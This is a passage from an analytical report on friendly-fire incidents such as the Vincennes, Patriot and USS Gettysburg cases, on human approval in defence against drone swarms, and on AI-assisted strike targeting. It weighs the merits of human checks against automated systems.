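The calculation is rough, because not every sortie passed near a battery or resembled a missile. But with 60 fire units and that many flights, the panel estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. A fault that occurs once in a million sightings would be enough to cause an accident or two.

### When the data were right and when the set-up was wrong

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before.

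Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft in descent. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. It also concluded that a captain who had relied on the ship's data system alone might not have fired. Each person who relayed information to the captain by voice had added another chance of error.

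How far accurate data clear the Vincennes's combat system of blame depends on whether its displays count as part of the system. The large displays in front of the captain, who held the firing key, did not show altitude. Somebody had to read it from a smaller screen and call it out, which made the accurate data less useful to him. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot cases to argue that such accidents often begin in software development, when contractors and the people who will use the system have too little contact.

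The same study discusses an earlier Patriot failure that operators could not have prevented by being more vigilant. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia that had been on for about 100 hours failed to engage an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The longer a battery ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked. This battery's clock was wrong by about a third of a second, and a Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long.

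An Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, with 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defences expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had moved their mobile short-range missile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, leaving it off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the international airport, but on the screen it appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report it, but his message did not reach the command centre. He then fired twice without the approval that procedures required.

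Iran had a human in the loop and a second human who was supposed to approve. It could also have taken the much simpler precaution of closing the airspace to civilian traffic for the night, but it left it open. A Canadian forensic team, which had no access to the crew or the launcher, found no evidence of premeditation but held Iran's authorities responsible for failures like these.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

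The most recent case with a published inquiry happened under the kind of pressure that Red Sea captains described. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane length or two behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

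The captain decided to fire because his team believed the jets were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The published findings do not show that any system had been left on automatic. The screen labelled the jets "unknown", not hostile. The team inferred the threat because they thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the group had come under attack from several missiles and drones that night.

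The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of why the cruiser had not identified the jets. Its IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and those on watch did not know it was out. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing over at the time and that the ship had taken no part in planning the night's strikes.

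The investigators still blamed the captain most heavily. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they found his decision wrong given the "totality of information" available. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025.

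U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes, all human: too little joint training, too little forceful backup on the cruiser and too little cohesion in the group. This list leaves out the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent over $55 million, about the price of the aircraft, on correcting faults in Aegis, which makes it hard to argue that the equipment was incidental.

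According to an unofficial commentary, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge before any shot and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. If so, the ship had another safeguard, which could block a shot the captain had ordered. But it relied on the same identification equipment that had helped to mislead him, so it would have added little protection when that equipment failed.

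People on other ships had better information. At 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's clock, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the staff had taken for an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to hold fire. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. Much of the argument about friction concerns the seconds before a shot, but here a fast way to stop the next one would have been at least as valuable.

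It is not yet clear whether the loss of three American F-15Es in March 2026 is another case of this kind. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, and that all six crew members were safe, but it gave no cause. Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, from unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles. If that is right, the losses have little to do with automatic ground defences.

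### Would more human involvement have helped?

Sorting the cases by who made the mistake casts doubt on the view that a human in the loop is the main safeguard.

| Case | Who fired | What the system showed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain, on a misread track | Civilian aircraft, climbing | A second reading of the altitude |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew, following the machine | Anti-radiation missile | IFF reply, wider air picture |
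| F/A-18, 2003 | Machine, in automatic mode | Ballistic missile | Confirmation of the mode before readying launchers |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator, on a misaligned radar | Target on a false bearing | Alignment, and the approval that the rules required |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain, filling a gap in the data | Unknown contact | Working IFF, knowledge of the flight plan |

In four of the five, a person chose to fire. Only the F/A-18 in 2003 fits the popular picture of a machine that shot by itself, and even there a person's order released it. (Phalanx has had accidents of that sort too. In 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the gun on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at decoy material that the battleship Missouri had released, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.)

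Requiring a second person's approval would probably have made little difference to the Tornado, because the shot met every rule. It might not have saved the F/A-18 either, since the people in charge also thought a ballistic missile was coming. Flight 752 is the best case for requiring a second person. If the launcher had been physically unable to fire without a code from headquarters, the operator's mistake alone could not have caused a launch. But such a lock would also prevent a battery from firing if its radio failed during a real attack.

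Vincennes and Gettysburg already had plenty of people. Somebody with different information and an easy way to use it would have helped, such as a controller on the carrier who knew which jets were still airborne. A display that clearly showed the captain the altitude would also have helped.

However, these cases can't show that human involvement does more harm than good, because inquiries are held after disasters, not after an operator recognises that a supposed missile is a friendly aircraft and holds fire. Without a count of such saves, we can't know whether crews prevent more wrongful shots than they cause.

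### Army practice, Navy practice and the remedies

The comparison by Kahn and colleagues comes closest to a test of two policies. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Training relied on rote drills, and crews learned to trust the system so much that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a wrong identification even though Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for 35 years and wrote *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 study for the Washington think tank CNAS. He came to regard an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

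The Navy assigned more people to Aegis and taught them that parts of it fail. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Yet the Navy also shot down Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither policy is safe in itself and that each needs matching training and procedures.

That seems right, but the comparison supports no stronger claim. The two services face different threats from different places, and a handful of accidents is too few to show which policy has the lower error rate. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and tells crews to send aircraft to look. If time is short and no correct reply comes, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." This is a pre-set firing rule, even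 though people apply it. By 2024, investigators were also faulting a Navy crew for trusting its equipment too much.

The obvious remedy is better identification. The Defense Science Board called for encrypted IFF to be properly repaired and for safe return corridors. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures don't slow the defender, because the delay falls on an aircraft that is nowhere near a battery. More than 20 years after the Tornado was shot down, though, a watch team could still fire without knowing that its IFF was broken, so a warning that the check has failed may be more useful than a better check.

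Another remedy is to leave automatic mode off until the crew needs it. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator oversight and control over Patriot's major actions. The risk is that the system may not be ready when an attack comes. When an Iraqi jet's missiles hit the Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was on standby. Aegis crews can limit their rules by area, speed and course, so a ship could let the system fire automatically at fast, low tracks from the open sea but require human approval for anything near the carrier's landing pattern. Such rules would still have been hard to apply to the Stark's attacker, because the jet came from a country that Washington did not regard as hostile.

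Inquiries recommend training more often than any other remedy, but it is also the easiest to cut from a budget. Patriot crews in 2003 had practised recognising threats in general, but not the ones Iraq had or false alarms. Gettysburg had spent seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. A crew that has seen many false alarms will probably make better use of the minute it has to decide, though nobody has published a measure of how much better.

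Americans for Responsible Innovation would intervene earlier. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that certification should come before the contract because the conditions for meaningful oversight of a system are largely fixed once it is fielded. The overly broad threat profile in the Tornado case supports this. The Aegis repairs since 2024 suggest that "largely fixed" is too strong, since software can change after fielding, but in this case the change came after the accident.

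Closing the airspace may be the easiest way to prevent wrongful shots. On 23 June 2025, shortly after Qatar closed its airspace, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base there. US officials said defenders shot down 13. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single Patriot engagement in American history and said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail. With few or no airliners overhead, nearly everything that looked like a missile was one, so fast fire carried much less risk of a wrongful shot than it had over Iraq in 2003.

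Patriot's recent record against a more adaptable opponent is worse. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, after Russia apparently modified the missiles to manoeuvre in their last seconds of flight. Neither a human veto nor more time to assess the missiles would have stopped them. Ukraine also needs its airspace every day for its own aircraft and drones, so it can't clear it as Qatar did for one evening.

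## Defending against drone swarms

A Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone, flies at about 115 miles per hour, roughly a sixth of the speed of a slow anti-ship missile. If a radar detects it four miles out, it arrives about two minutes later; from twelve miles it takes six. A crew facing one such drone can usually spare ten seconds to check what it is. A crew facing 60 of them can't, because the checks have to queue. (People use "swarm" both for drones that coordinate with one another in flight and for any large number that arrive together. For an operator who has to approve every shot, the number matters more than the coordination.)

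### Why one-by-one approval fails

Suppose 60 drones arrive over 120 seconds and an operator needs 10 seconds to confirm each one. One operator clears 12, and 48 go unchecked. With $n$ drones, $s$ seconds per check and $T$ seconds in all, the number of operators needed is

$$k = \frac{n \times s}{T} = \frac{60 \times 10}{120} = 5$$

Five operators have no spare capacity. If the average check takes 12 seconds, they clear only 50 drones. Bunched arrivals cause delays even when the operators can clear the total in time. If 30 of the drones arrive in the first 30 seconds and the rest spread out over the next 90, the five operators catch up by the end. But a drone that arrives at 30 seconds waits 30 seconds before anyone looks at it, and by then it is 1.5 km closer.

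Earlier detection helps less against a swarm than against a single missile. An extra minute of warning lets one operator check six more drones, but if the waves keep coming, the operator can still check only six a minute.

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a CNAS study, describes how a US Army brigade defended eight bases in the Middle East. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones. Soldiers did everything by hand. They had between 30 seconds and two minutes for each drone, and had to go through as many as 14 menus and clicks before they could fire. However, the drones mostly came in ones and twos, and the largest attack was five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. At 30 seconds per drone, one operator would deal with four of the 60 drones in the example.

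Pettyjohn and Campbell predict that this one-at-a-time process will fail against larger attacks, and the arithmetic makes this hard to dispute. They also ran a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan. One of its scripted attacks sent three salvos of six drones, two minutes apart. An operator who needed 10 seconds per drone would finish each salvo with a minute to spare. Another attack sent about 220 drones, which would keep the same operator busy for about 37 minutes.

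### Approving many drones at once

An operator can save time by approving several targets in one decision. The times below are invented.

| What the operator approves | Decisions | Time needed | What the operator no longer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone | 60 × 10 s | 600 s | – |
| Groups of ten | 6 × 15 s | 90 s | Whether every object in the group belongs there |
| Everything in each of three zones | 3 × 20 s | 60 s | What each object is, and what enters later |
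| Everything that fits a profile, for two minutes | 1 × 20 s | 20 s | Whether the situation has changed since |

One operator can keep up when approving a zone or a time window, because 600 drones would take no longer to approve than 60. But more drones still mean more mistakes on average. If the software mislabels 1% of objects, independently of one another, the chance of at least one mistake among 60 is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%. Real mistakes may also come in batches, for example when a flight of friendly drones has the wrong identification code.

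The operator can still make a useful judgement before approving a zone by checking whether any friendly aircraft are due to pass through it. Someone with the flight plan may answer that question better than someone who has ten seconds to look at a blip. The crew of the Gettysburg lacked this information about friendly flights.

Letting the system fire while a person supervises also leaves too little time for human judgement. With 60 engagements in 120 seconds, the supervisor has two seconds to veto each one. A button that stops all firing is more practical, but it leaves the base undefended while it is pressed.

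Software could instead handle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to an operator. If it referred ten of the 60, one operator could check them in 100 seconds. This is probably the best approach when operators are scarce, but it risks Talbert's triage trap, because the software might mistake a light aircraft for a clear case and never refer it.

### From detection to reassignment

Detection is often the hardest step. Most air-defence radars are suited to fast, high-flying jets, but the militias' drones sometimes flew below 100 feet. Most of the brigade's radars had a range of only four miles. Pettyjohn and Campbell say this left under a minute to act, presumably after allowing for the interceptor's flight. Older radars also showed dozens of false tracks. Ukraine listens for Shaheds with microphones on mobile phone towers. Soldiers on both sides of the war carry receivers that pick up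 the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but these cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing.

Next, the defenders have to separate hostile drones from birds, decoys and friendly aircraft. On 18 October 2023, the crew at al-Tanf, a US garrison in Syria, had orders to identify drones visually before firing. Doing so took too long, and a drone hit the base. The brigade's crews later switched to what Pettyjohn and Campbell call a "duck test". They treated an object as hostile if it was where no American aircraft should be and was flying towards the base at the speed and height of known enemy drones.

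This is evidence for Talbert's rule, since a force relaxed a check and did well afterwards. It is hard to say how much the change contributed, because the brigade also trained its junior officers for the task, and al-Asad, a base in Iraq that stopped 39 drones in a row, had flat surroundings and better radars. A count of drones stopped also doesn't measure how often the looser test endangered friendly aircraft. The militias had a partial counter to the looser test, because they programmed drones to fly along the corridors American aircraft used for landing.

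In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The radar detected it, but the crew dismissed the contact without investigating, as too far away, too slow or "possibly birds or trash". Software that kept flagging the track might have helped, but a looser firing rule wouldn't have, because the crew thought there was nothing to fire at.

The defence must then assign a weapon to each hostile drone. A "greedy" rule, which repeatedly picks the pairing with the highest chance of success, can work badly. Suppose interceptor A has a 90% chance against drone X and 80% against drone Y, while interceptor B has a 70% chance against X and can't reach Y. The greedy rule sends A after X, so Y certainly gets through. Sending A after Y and B after X gives a 56% chance of stopping both. With ten interceptors and ten drones, there are over 3.6 million ways to pair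 them. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulation in which a greedy rule left only a 7% chance of stopping every drone. In that setting, the quality of the assignment mattered more than anything else the researchers varied.

There is a case for automating assignment even when the crew has enough time, because software can do it better. Automating assignment also gives up less human judgment than automating identification, as long as people have already decided which targets are hostile and which sites to protect first. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) proposes software that ranks incoming drones while an operator approves or changes the list. There would still be a queue if the operator approved the drones one at a time, and approving the whole list at once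 would be group approval.

After firing, the defenders check what they hit and reassign weapons to the remaining drones. An interceptor may have missed, or a gun may have destroyed its target first. The operator would need to approve every switch if the original approval was for "interceptor 7 against drone 12", but not if it was for drone 12 as a target.

### What a wrong shot does

Jamming is usually the weapon that does the least harm when used on a friendly drone by mistake. It either cuts the control link, so the drone flies home or falls, or blocks satellite navigation, so the drone drifts off course. The drone may survive, but if it falls or drifts it can still hurt somebody. Jamming did nothing against the militias' drones because they followed stored routes and needed no signal.

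Guns can destroy a friendly aircraft, and rounds that miss fall back to the ground, but the guns' short range limits who they can harm. A long-range missile can reach an aircraft hundreds of miles away, so a misidentification puts many more people at risk.

An interceptor drone is slower than a missile, so an operator with a working radio link has more time to call it off. If nobody calls it off, the likely loss is another small drone and anything the debris hits.

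A laser has to stay on one target for a while to destroy it, so an operator who notices a mistake quickly can switch it off. A beam that misses its target keeps going. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that fear of damaging other objects in the sky, including satellites, has severely limited American laser tests.

High-power microwaves can disable the electronics of many small drones at once, within a few kilometres. They may be the best weapon against a dense swarm, but they also put friendly electronics in the beam at risk. Since an operator can't approve each target separately, they have to approve the whole zone the beam will cover.

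### What forces use and test

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor reportedly needs no approval for each intercept. But Outlook India reports that in June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptors in which the operator selects the target and orders the engagement, and the drone then guides itself. These may be different machines, or similar ones under different orders. An operator who only picks targets can work much faster than one who steers every interceptor to the end, but must still handle incoming drones one at a time. The Cipher Brief argues that individual approval can lead to more deaths in a saturation attack. This limit on the operator's speed supports that argument, but nobody can say how many more deaths without knowing the interception rates with and without individual approval.

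Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land, but this works less well against drones because they can turn. Israel's defence ministry said in 2025 that soldiers had shot down dozens of drones with prototype lasers during the war with Hezbollah. This is the ministry's own count of successes, and it doesn't show how many drones the lasers missed or how much the operators decided.

American experience gives good reason to distrust manufacturers' claims. The prototypes that the Army brigade received had easily beaten imitation enemy drones at home, but Pettyjohn and Campbell report that all of them failed against real ones. Every successful intercept came from an established weapon, most often the Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor. The Army also sent four vehicle-mounted lasers to the region in 2024, but soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. An Army microwave weapon did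 well in an exercise in the Philippines in May 2025, but one exercise is limited evidence.

The US Navy planned to add Coyote and Roadrunner interceptors to its destroyers. Both can loiter and intercept drones automatically, which might spare the weapons officer some decisions. In early 2026, the Pentagon reported that its counter-drone task force had licensed a common command system. That should help with the brigade's complaint that soldiers had to watch several separate screens, but the Pentagon did not report how well the system performs.

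### The Pentagon's memorandum of September 2026

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 concerns a different delay, the weeks and months that offices take to approve counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials should grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The task force also gets a role in legal reviews, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles*.

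*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones. His memorandum leaves the rules for firing at drones unchanged. According to the Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the memorandum "does not change existing policies or procedures governing operational c-UAS [counter-drone] use". A separate policy of December 2025 already gave commanders discretion to defend bases in the United States against "all manner of" drone threats, according to the Department of War's *Fact Sheet*.

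Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that this version has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections are administrative. They remove references to a deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

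The memorandum could still affect human control indirectly. A review before fielding doesn't slow the defence in battle, and it lets somebody check whether the display will show a friendly drone or whether the operator can stop a salvo. The brigade's failed prototypes suggest that the old tests were too easy, which faster approval won't fix. A base that waits months for permission does have a weaker defence in the meantime, and Hegseth is right to take that into account. But he has made refusing a request more work than granting one, which will probably lead to more approvals in doubtful cases.

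### When a mistaken shot is expensive

The main reason to relax checks before firing on drones is that nobody is aboard them. In the earlier inequality, $C_{wrong}$ is tiny if a mistaken shot hits a bird or a cheap friendly drone.

The average harm from a mistaken shot depends heavily on rare mistakes, though. Suppose 99 in 100 mistaken shots destroy something worth 0.1 units and one hits an airliner, which the earlier example valued at 300. The average mistake then does about 3.1 units of harm, and the airliner accounts for 3 of them. Keeping automatic fire away from airliners would therefore reduce harm more than getting better at recognising friendly drones. An airliner in cruise is easy to tell from a Shahed by its speed and height, but a small private plane can look quite similar on radar.

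Firing at a harmless target can still cause disruption. In February 2026, US border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at what they thought were drug cartels' drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that the targets were metallic party balloons. The officers had not coordinated with the civil aviation authority, which soon afterwards temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport.

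Friendly drones are also becoming harder to avoid hitting. In Ukraine, both sides fly the same commercial models, so a drone's shape may not reveal whose it is. Interceptor drones make identification harder because each one is another small object flying towards the swarm. Falling debris is also a danger. A Shahed-136 carries a payload of 40 to 90 pounds, which may land on a street if the drone is hit over a city. Defenders can draw their firing zones to avoid the places where debris would do the most harm, if they can hit the drones elsewhere.

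Firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor. Suppose a base has 50 interceptors that never miss, and 60 drones approach, half of them decoys. If the defenders can't tell them apart and fire at 50 of them, about five real drones will get through. If they can identify ten of the decoys, they have enough interceptors for the other 50 drones. Checking targets before firing can therefore keep the defenders from running out of interceptors, as well as prevent wrongful harm.

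Pettyjohn and Campbell put the price of a Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000, a Coyote at about $126,500 and an SM-6 naval missile at nearly $6 million. The Navy fired over a billion dollars' worth of interceptors in the Red Sea. Defense Daily reports that the Congressional Budget Office estimates the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025.

A sensible compromise might be to let software fire guns and cheap rockets freely within a cleared zone, while a person approves each expensive missile. Ukraine already uses gun trucks as its first line against Shaheds and saves Patriot missiles for cruise and ballistic missiles and for drones that threaten critical sites. It does this because Patriot missiles are scarce, but dividing the weapons this way would also leave the operator with fewer and more important decisions.

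### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

An attack drone can use similar software to choose a target on the ground. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators are believed to have programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its own aim point, such as the propane tanks.

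The evidence for this is fairly good. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. None in the group of about six transmitted radio signals, so they can't have coordinated by radio and were a swarm only in the loose sense. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The one in the strike drone was not encrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and the code listing what kinds of object to attack. But these findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, Russia has not publicly confirmed them, and the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

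People had chosen to send the drone, carrying explosives, to a petrol station in a city. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* also says it never reached its intended target, so the software does not seem to have mistaken people for a target. A pilot might have steered around the building or called off the attack, but the drone had no antenna, so nobody could intervene.

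An Octopus and this Molniya both pick the final object without a person's approval, but the Molniya's operators had no incoming attack to beat and could have taken as long as they liked to decide. A rule based only on the lack of approval would miss this difference. Autonomy made the Molniya resistant to jamming because it didn't need a radio link. If its operators had switched off the software, they would have had to give up one attack, whereas defenders who switch off an automatic defence during a raid may be killed.

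Drones like this are also harder to defend against, because neither receivers that detect a control link nor jammers that cut it work against them. Ukraine is developing them too. Its former defence minister told the Times that the country had tested an autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Crimea, and Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

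Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Nets can stop drones without anyone approving each interception, however many arrive, but Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that nets give limited protection against gravity bombs and timed fuses.

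## Planned strikes: the checks that take time and what AI does to them

A staff planning to bomb a building tomorrow has time for checks that defenders facing a swarm have to skip. Armed forces run a series of them, each meant to catch a different kind of mistake. Software can now do much of this work in minutes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab after the target had gone through this process, according to officials quoted in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

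### From a file to a launch

Target development starts from what the commander wants to achieve. If the aim is to stop an enemy navy from closing a strait, analysts work out what that navy depends on, such as harbours, fuel and headquarters, and then pick sites. For each site they open a file recording its location, its function and the reason for attacking it. This step should exclude targets whose loss would make no difference to the war. Analysts often do this work years ahead, so even a thorough file may describe a building that has since changed use.

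During vetting, analysts, often from other agencies, check whether the intelligence in the file correctly identifies the site and is still current. This step failed in May 1999, after the CIA proposed bombing a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. An American bomber accurately hit the building the CIA had picked out, but it was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that July that officers had used a flawed method to turn a street address into a location. The databases that reviewers consulted still listed the embassy at its old address, years after it had moved. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and telephoned colleagues, but the mission went ahead.

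Validation determines whether the force may attack a correctly identified target and whether doing so fits the mission. Lawyers compare the target with the law of war, and planners compare it with the rules of engagement and the commander's aims. Under British doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should.

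The no-strike list contains places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. A place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for fighting, so staffs have a procedure for removing entries. A computer can compare a target's coordinates with the list almost instantly. But the list protects a place only if somebody has entered it correctly, and an entry at the Chinese embassy's old address could not protect the new building.

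The staff then estimate how much harm the attack would do to civilians nearby. The US method has five levels. At the lower levels, the staff look up how far each weapon's blast and fragments reach. If anything civilian lies within that distance, they try a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another angle. At the highest level they estimate casualties. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$N = A \times \rho \times c$$

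where $A$ is the floor area the weapon affects, $\rho$ is the number of civilians per square metre and $c$ is the share of them it would kill or injure. Suppose a bomb would affect 1,000 square metres of flats and hurt half the people there. With one resident per 10 square metres in the evening, the estimate is 50 casualties. At midday, with one per 50 square metres, it is 10. A smaller bomb that affects 200 square metres would reduce it to two.

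The staff base $\rho$ mainly on what the building is for. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the staff will assume that no civilians are inside, and $N$ will be zero for the building whichever weapon they choose. The estimate therefore can't reveal that the target is a school, though it can reveal a school next door.

The estimate also affects who may approve the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's consent for any planned air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved. The rule may still have discouraged planners from proposing others.

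Somebody should look at the target again just before release. A pilot or an analyst watching live video might see a bus pull up outside. A Tomahawk cruise missile has no pilot and may fly for an hour or more, so the last check depends on someone watching the target by other means. Current versions can receive new orders by satellite during the flight, so diverting one after launch is technically possible.

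Published sources rarely say how long each of these steps takes. The air schedule of 72 to 96 hours indicates the pace, but much of the work on a fixed target happens long before that schedule begins. The Los Angeles Times reports that staffs used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven.

Extra checks add little if they all rely on the same source. If five reviewers each independently miss a particular error one time in five, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But if they all rely on the same outdated entry, they will almost certainly all miss it. Tenet admitted that reviewers of the Belgrade target had compared it with data that contained the original mistake.

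### The same checks in minutes

Dynamic targeting compresses these steps for targets that must be struck quickly, such as a missile launcher that has just left its tunnel. Live video replaces much of the file. The staff use tables of weapon effects that they prepared earlier, a lawyer sits in the operations room, and a senior commander has already delegated the power to approve certain strikes. The checks are the same, but each person has less time to catch a mistake in an earlier check.

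Evidence from past wars suggests that hurried strikes are more dangerous to civilians than planned ones. *"Troops in Contact"*, a 2008 Human Rights Watch study of Afghanistan, found that planned air strikes in 2006 and 2007 rarely killed civilians. Most deaths came from rapid strikes, often in support of ground troops under attack. The organisation's 2003 study of Iraq, *Off Target*, counted 50 American air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders. None killed its intended target, but they killed dozens of civilians. The failed bombing of the Baghdad neighbourhood in April 2003 was one of these strikes.

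Lack of time was probably only part of the cause. Troops under attack need help near the fighting, where civilians may be sheltering, and the strikes on Iraqi leaders relied on satellite phone positions accurate only to within about 100 metres. An extra hour would not have made those positions more accurate, and the leader might have left by then.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that a crew can watch for hours and still decide wrongly. Three days earlier, a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American service members, and forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that might carry another bomb. They followed one for about eight hours and interpreted the driver's errands as preparations for an attack. The driver was an aid worker, and the missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Air Force's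 review, found that confirmation bias had affected the crew's interpretation and that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking carefully. The long observation did little good because everyone was looking for signs of the same plot. A fresh viewer might have stopped the strike, even with only those two minutes to watch.

### What the law requires

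These steps put three legal duties into practice. *Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The third duty is to take *feasible precautions*, which are set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

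The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. But Human Rights Watch treats the duties to verify and to cancel as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure whether a school is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The Pentagon has long disputed parts of that rule, though since 2023 its manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

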